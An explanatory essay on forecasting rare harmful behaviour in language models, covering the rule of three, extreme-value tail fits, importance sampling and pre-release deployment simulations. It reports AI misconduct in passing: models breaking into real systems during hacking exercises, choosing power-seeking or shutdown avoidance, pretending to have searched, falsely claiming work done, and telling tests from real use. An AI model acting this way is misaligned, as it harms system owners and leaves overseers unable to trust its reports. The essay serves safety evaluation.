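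Evaluators can also detect an ability late if they stop an existing test too early. An AISI simulation called The Last Ones takes a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. Every model would have failed under the 2.5-million-token limit that AISI used for its trend, and evaluators could have wrongly concluded that the models lacked the ability.

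## Harmful behaviour too rare to appear in testing

A test can also miss a harmful behaviour because it is rare. Developers usually test a model on hundreds to thousands of queries, while users send deployed models billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A failure that occurs once in a million answers will almost certainly not appear in the tests but will occur thousands of times a day in use.

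### What a clean record allows

Suppose a model fails on each query with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in *n* queries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × log(1 − *p*) = log(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives the rule of three, *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications, provided there were more than 30 patients.

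After 10,000 tests with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, which allows up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. If the true rate were one in a million, 10,000 tests would find no failures 99% of the time, but a billion uses would still produce about 1,000. To lower the bound to one expected failure in a billion uses, the developer would need three billion tests with no failures.

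The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it as a cautious estimate can backfire in later calculations. Priors meant to be neutral can also give different estimates. After 10,000 clean tests, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives an average estimate of about 100,000 failures per billion uses, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives about 50,000. As with rare jumps in capability, an analyst with few or no events does better to use outside evidence, such as the failure rates of earlier models.

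The rule also requires the software that grades the answers to catch every failure. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Testing 100 rewordings of each of 100 questions gives 10,000 queries, but these may contain little more information than 100 independent tests.

More seriously, the bound applies only to queries like those in the test. Suppose one real query in 1,000 is of a kind that the test omits, and the model fails on 1% of these. It will fail 10,000 times in a billion uses, and more testing on the old queries will not reveal these failures. Anthropic described such a gap in 2026, after Claude models broke into real systems during misconfigured hacking exercises. It had never tested an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the systems were real. Its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour that severe.

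### Measuring how close each query came

A language model picks its words partly at random, so a query that it refuses 999 times may still get a harmful answer on the thousandth. When a test finds no harmful answers, its results don't distinguish queries that almost produced one from queries that never would. Jones and colleagues instead measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the behaviour.

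They then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the largest value in a big sample follows one of three families of curves. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family. They convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. For high scores, the Gumbel assumption gives a straight line:

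log(share of queries that score above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

The slope *a* is negative because high scores are rare. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. Setting the share to 1/*n* gives the score that one query in *n* should exceed:

ψ(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

(The paper prints this formula with −*b*, which doesn't follow from the line before it.) Converting the score back into a probability shows that every tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −log *p* by the same factor.

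For example, suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The magnitude of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3, and the forecast applies the same factor to each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| One query in | Exponent | Probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
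| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.21% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

At a probability of 1.7%, someone who sent the same query 100 times would have an 81% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. But the forecast is sensitive to the few highest values. If the exponent at one in 1,000 had been 4.5 instead of 4, the forecast for one in a million would have been 1.3%, and if it had been 3.5, the forecast would have been 20%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this noise, though all ten come from the same small sample.

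### Three quantities to forecast

Jones and colleagues use the tail to forecast three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries. In the example, it is about 1.7% for 100,000 queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the example gives about one query in 2.6 million.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of *n* queries once, or 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

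Aggregate risk can be high even when the worst-query risk is tiny. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. To forecast aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues draw most of the per-query probabilities from the evaluation's measurements and the highest ones from the fitted tail.

### How accurate the forecasts were

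In the main experiment, a language model without the usual refusal training wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability that a model would give one particular sentence containing the key information, because they could calculate this without sampling thousands of answers. They predicted worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 queries using 100 to 1,000 others from the same pool. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, each before and after safety training.

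The comparison method, a log-normal fit, assumes that the scores of all the queries follow a bell curve, so its forecast of the extremes depends mainly on ordinary queries. The errors below are average misses in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity | Tail method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
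| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The tail method is clearly better, but its forecasts still missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 2,500. Larger evaluations helped, and when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

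The direction of the errors matters too, because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. A bell curve falls faster than a Gumbel tail at high scores, which probably explains the difference.

Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku that was closer to real misuse. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked for a keyword from the dangerous instructions. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. They were also right in 75% of cases about whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

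The method also worked for choices such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. In this test, the model answered multiple-choice questions under varying standing instructions of the kind a business might give it. When no instructions in the evaluation had produced the harmful choice, the forecasts of behaviour frequency were off by 1.05 orders of magnitude, compared with 4.10 for the log-normal fit. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does when it can act freely.

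All these tests extend the evaluation by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion would take six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but confirming this would require measuring the probabilities for an enormous number of queries. In a separate experiment on choosing between two query-writing models, their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further ahead they went.

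### What breaks the extrapolation

The test queries and the later queries came from the same source, so the experiments didn't test what happens when users start asking different things. Real users also adapt: someone trying to get dangerous instructions finds a query that nearly worked and improves it, rather than sending a million random ones. They can reach the far end of the tail after a few dozen attempts, and a forecast based on the number of queries will then be much too low.

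A fitted tail also applies to only one model. New training can change its slope as well as its level, so the developer has to measure the probabilities again for each release. A behaviour that first appears in a new model will have no forecast until someone thinks to look for it.

The hardest failure to detect occurs when the tail has more than one source. Suppose ordinary queries follow the table above, but one query in 50,000 has an unusual format that makes the model give a harmful answer half the time. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has only a 2% chance of including one. The fit will look excellent and predict a worst-query risk of 1.7% for 100,000 queries, even though there is an 86% chance that at least one of those queries has a risk of 50%. Fitting the tail on part of the evaluation and checking it on the rest would not help, because neither part is likely to contain the unusual format.

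### Cheaper ways to sample rare answers

Most of the later work tries to measure small probabilities with fewer samples, which would make the inputs to a tail forecast cheaper. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), uses importance sampling. They create an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity, sample answers from that version, and correct for the fact that it misbehaves more often:

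estimated probability = average of [1 if the answer is harmful, otherwise 0] × (answer's probability under the real model/its probability under the unsafe one)

If a harmful answer has a probability of one in a million under the real model and one in ten under the unsafe one, each harmful sample counts as 0.00001. A thousand samples from the unsafe model would contain about 100 harmful answers and give the right estimate, whereas direct sampling would need several million.

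Angell and colleagues also come closest to repeating the work of Jones and colleagues. They divided 7,725 queries into an evaluation set (30%) and a deployment set (70%), and found that they could use the evaluation set to predict the chance of a very risky query in the deployment set. This test was much easier than Jones and colleagues' because the deployment set was little more than twice as large as the evaluation set. The queries were 25 rewordings of each of 309 original queries. If rewordings of the same original ended up in both sets, the test had leakage, because the cases in the two sets were not independent.

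Importance sampling fails when the unsafe version rarely produces some kinds of harm that the real model does produce. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. Most estimates are then too low, and occasionally one sample gets so much weight that the estimate is useless. The paper's motivation is that a billion users running agents continuously could see many failures even at a rate of one in a billion.

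Such methods are hard to check because the true probability is unknown. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) compares several methods with direct sampling from a small model that writes children's stories. With 1,048,576 direct samples, the estimated probability of a toxic story was 0.00124%, which corresponds to 13 toxic stories. The standard error from chance alone is about 28% of that estimate. Achieving the same precision for a behaviour a thousand times rarer would take about a billion samples. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe the field as still in its infancy.

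### Forecasts checked against real use

The most important way to validate a forecast is to publish it before release and compare it with how the model behaves with real users. Only one published study appears to have done this systematically. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four of OpenAI's models.

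One method is to take real conversations with the previous model, delete its last answer and have the new model write a replacement. Another model then grades the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or false claims about completed work. The share of bad replacements is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in use. After release, the same grader measures the actual rate in real conversations.

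Real conversations also give the new model fewer signs that it is being tested. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each traditional evaluation as tests, but only 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

Williams and colleagues scored forecasts for three releases. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before release, then improved the method and registered new ones after release but before looking at the outcomes. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale across the three releases.

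That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for a baseline that assumes no change from GPT-5.2. The forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average and the baseline by 1.80. Williams and colleagues had predicted that their method would beat this baseline on a version of the log score, but neither the pre-release forecasts (*p* = 0.64) nor the final ones (*p* = 0.66) did so significantly.

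They argue that simulation is most useful when behaviour changes. In eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than a baseline that assumes no change. However, nobody knows in advance which categories will change, and selecting them afterwards puts that baseline at a disadvantage. A forecaster can act only on the changes that the simulation predicts. It predicted a change of at least that size in eight categories, and was closer than the baseline in only four of them.

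The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation software and the real product. When Williams and colleagues removed that source of error, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can fix such differences more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

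A constant bias in the simulation also cancels out if the forecaster compares two simulations. For harassment, the simulated rate was 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a fall of 3%. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54 for GPT-5.4. The actual rate was 63.4, so this forecast was much closer than the direct forecast of 36.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares simulations in this way. It also reports a median error of a factor of 1.2 when OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations, but that tests the software rather than a forecast. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

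### Old conversations and new agents

Outside researchers don't have access to recent private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were still informative, with 95% within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents, such as lying about tools. These results directly measure how much a change in the query distribution can affect forecasts.

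Agents are also harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, websites and other systems that change. An unreleased model can't safely repeat its predecessor's work on live systems, so Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. Given the original code and records of past tool use, it imitated them well enough that a model trying to tell real work from simulated work was right only about half the time. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. By the rule of three, a behaviour absent from all of them could still occur as often as once in 18,000 tasks.

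### The rarest failures remain unchecked

The 20 behaviours in OpenAI's comparison were uncommon, but even the rarest occurred about twice per 100,000 answers with GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. Their search for new kinds of misbehaviour was even less sensitive, because they assumed that reviewers would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, they could rule out only rates above about one in 35,000.

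The tail method is meant for such rare failures, but it has not had a comparable test against real use. A developer could run one on its own records by fitting the tail to 100,000 conversations, registering a forecast for the next ten million, and measuring what happened. The grader would need to be extremely accurate. If the real failure rate were one in ten million and the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 100,000, it would produce about 100 false alarms for every real failure. People would have to check the flagged answers before anyone could score the forecast.
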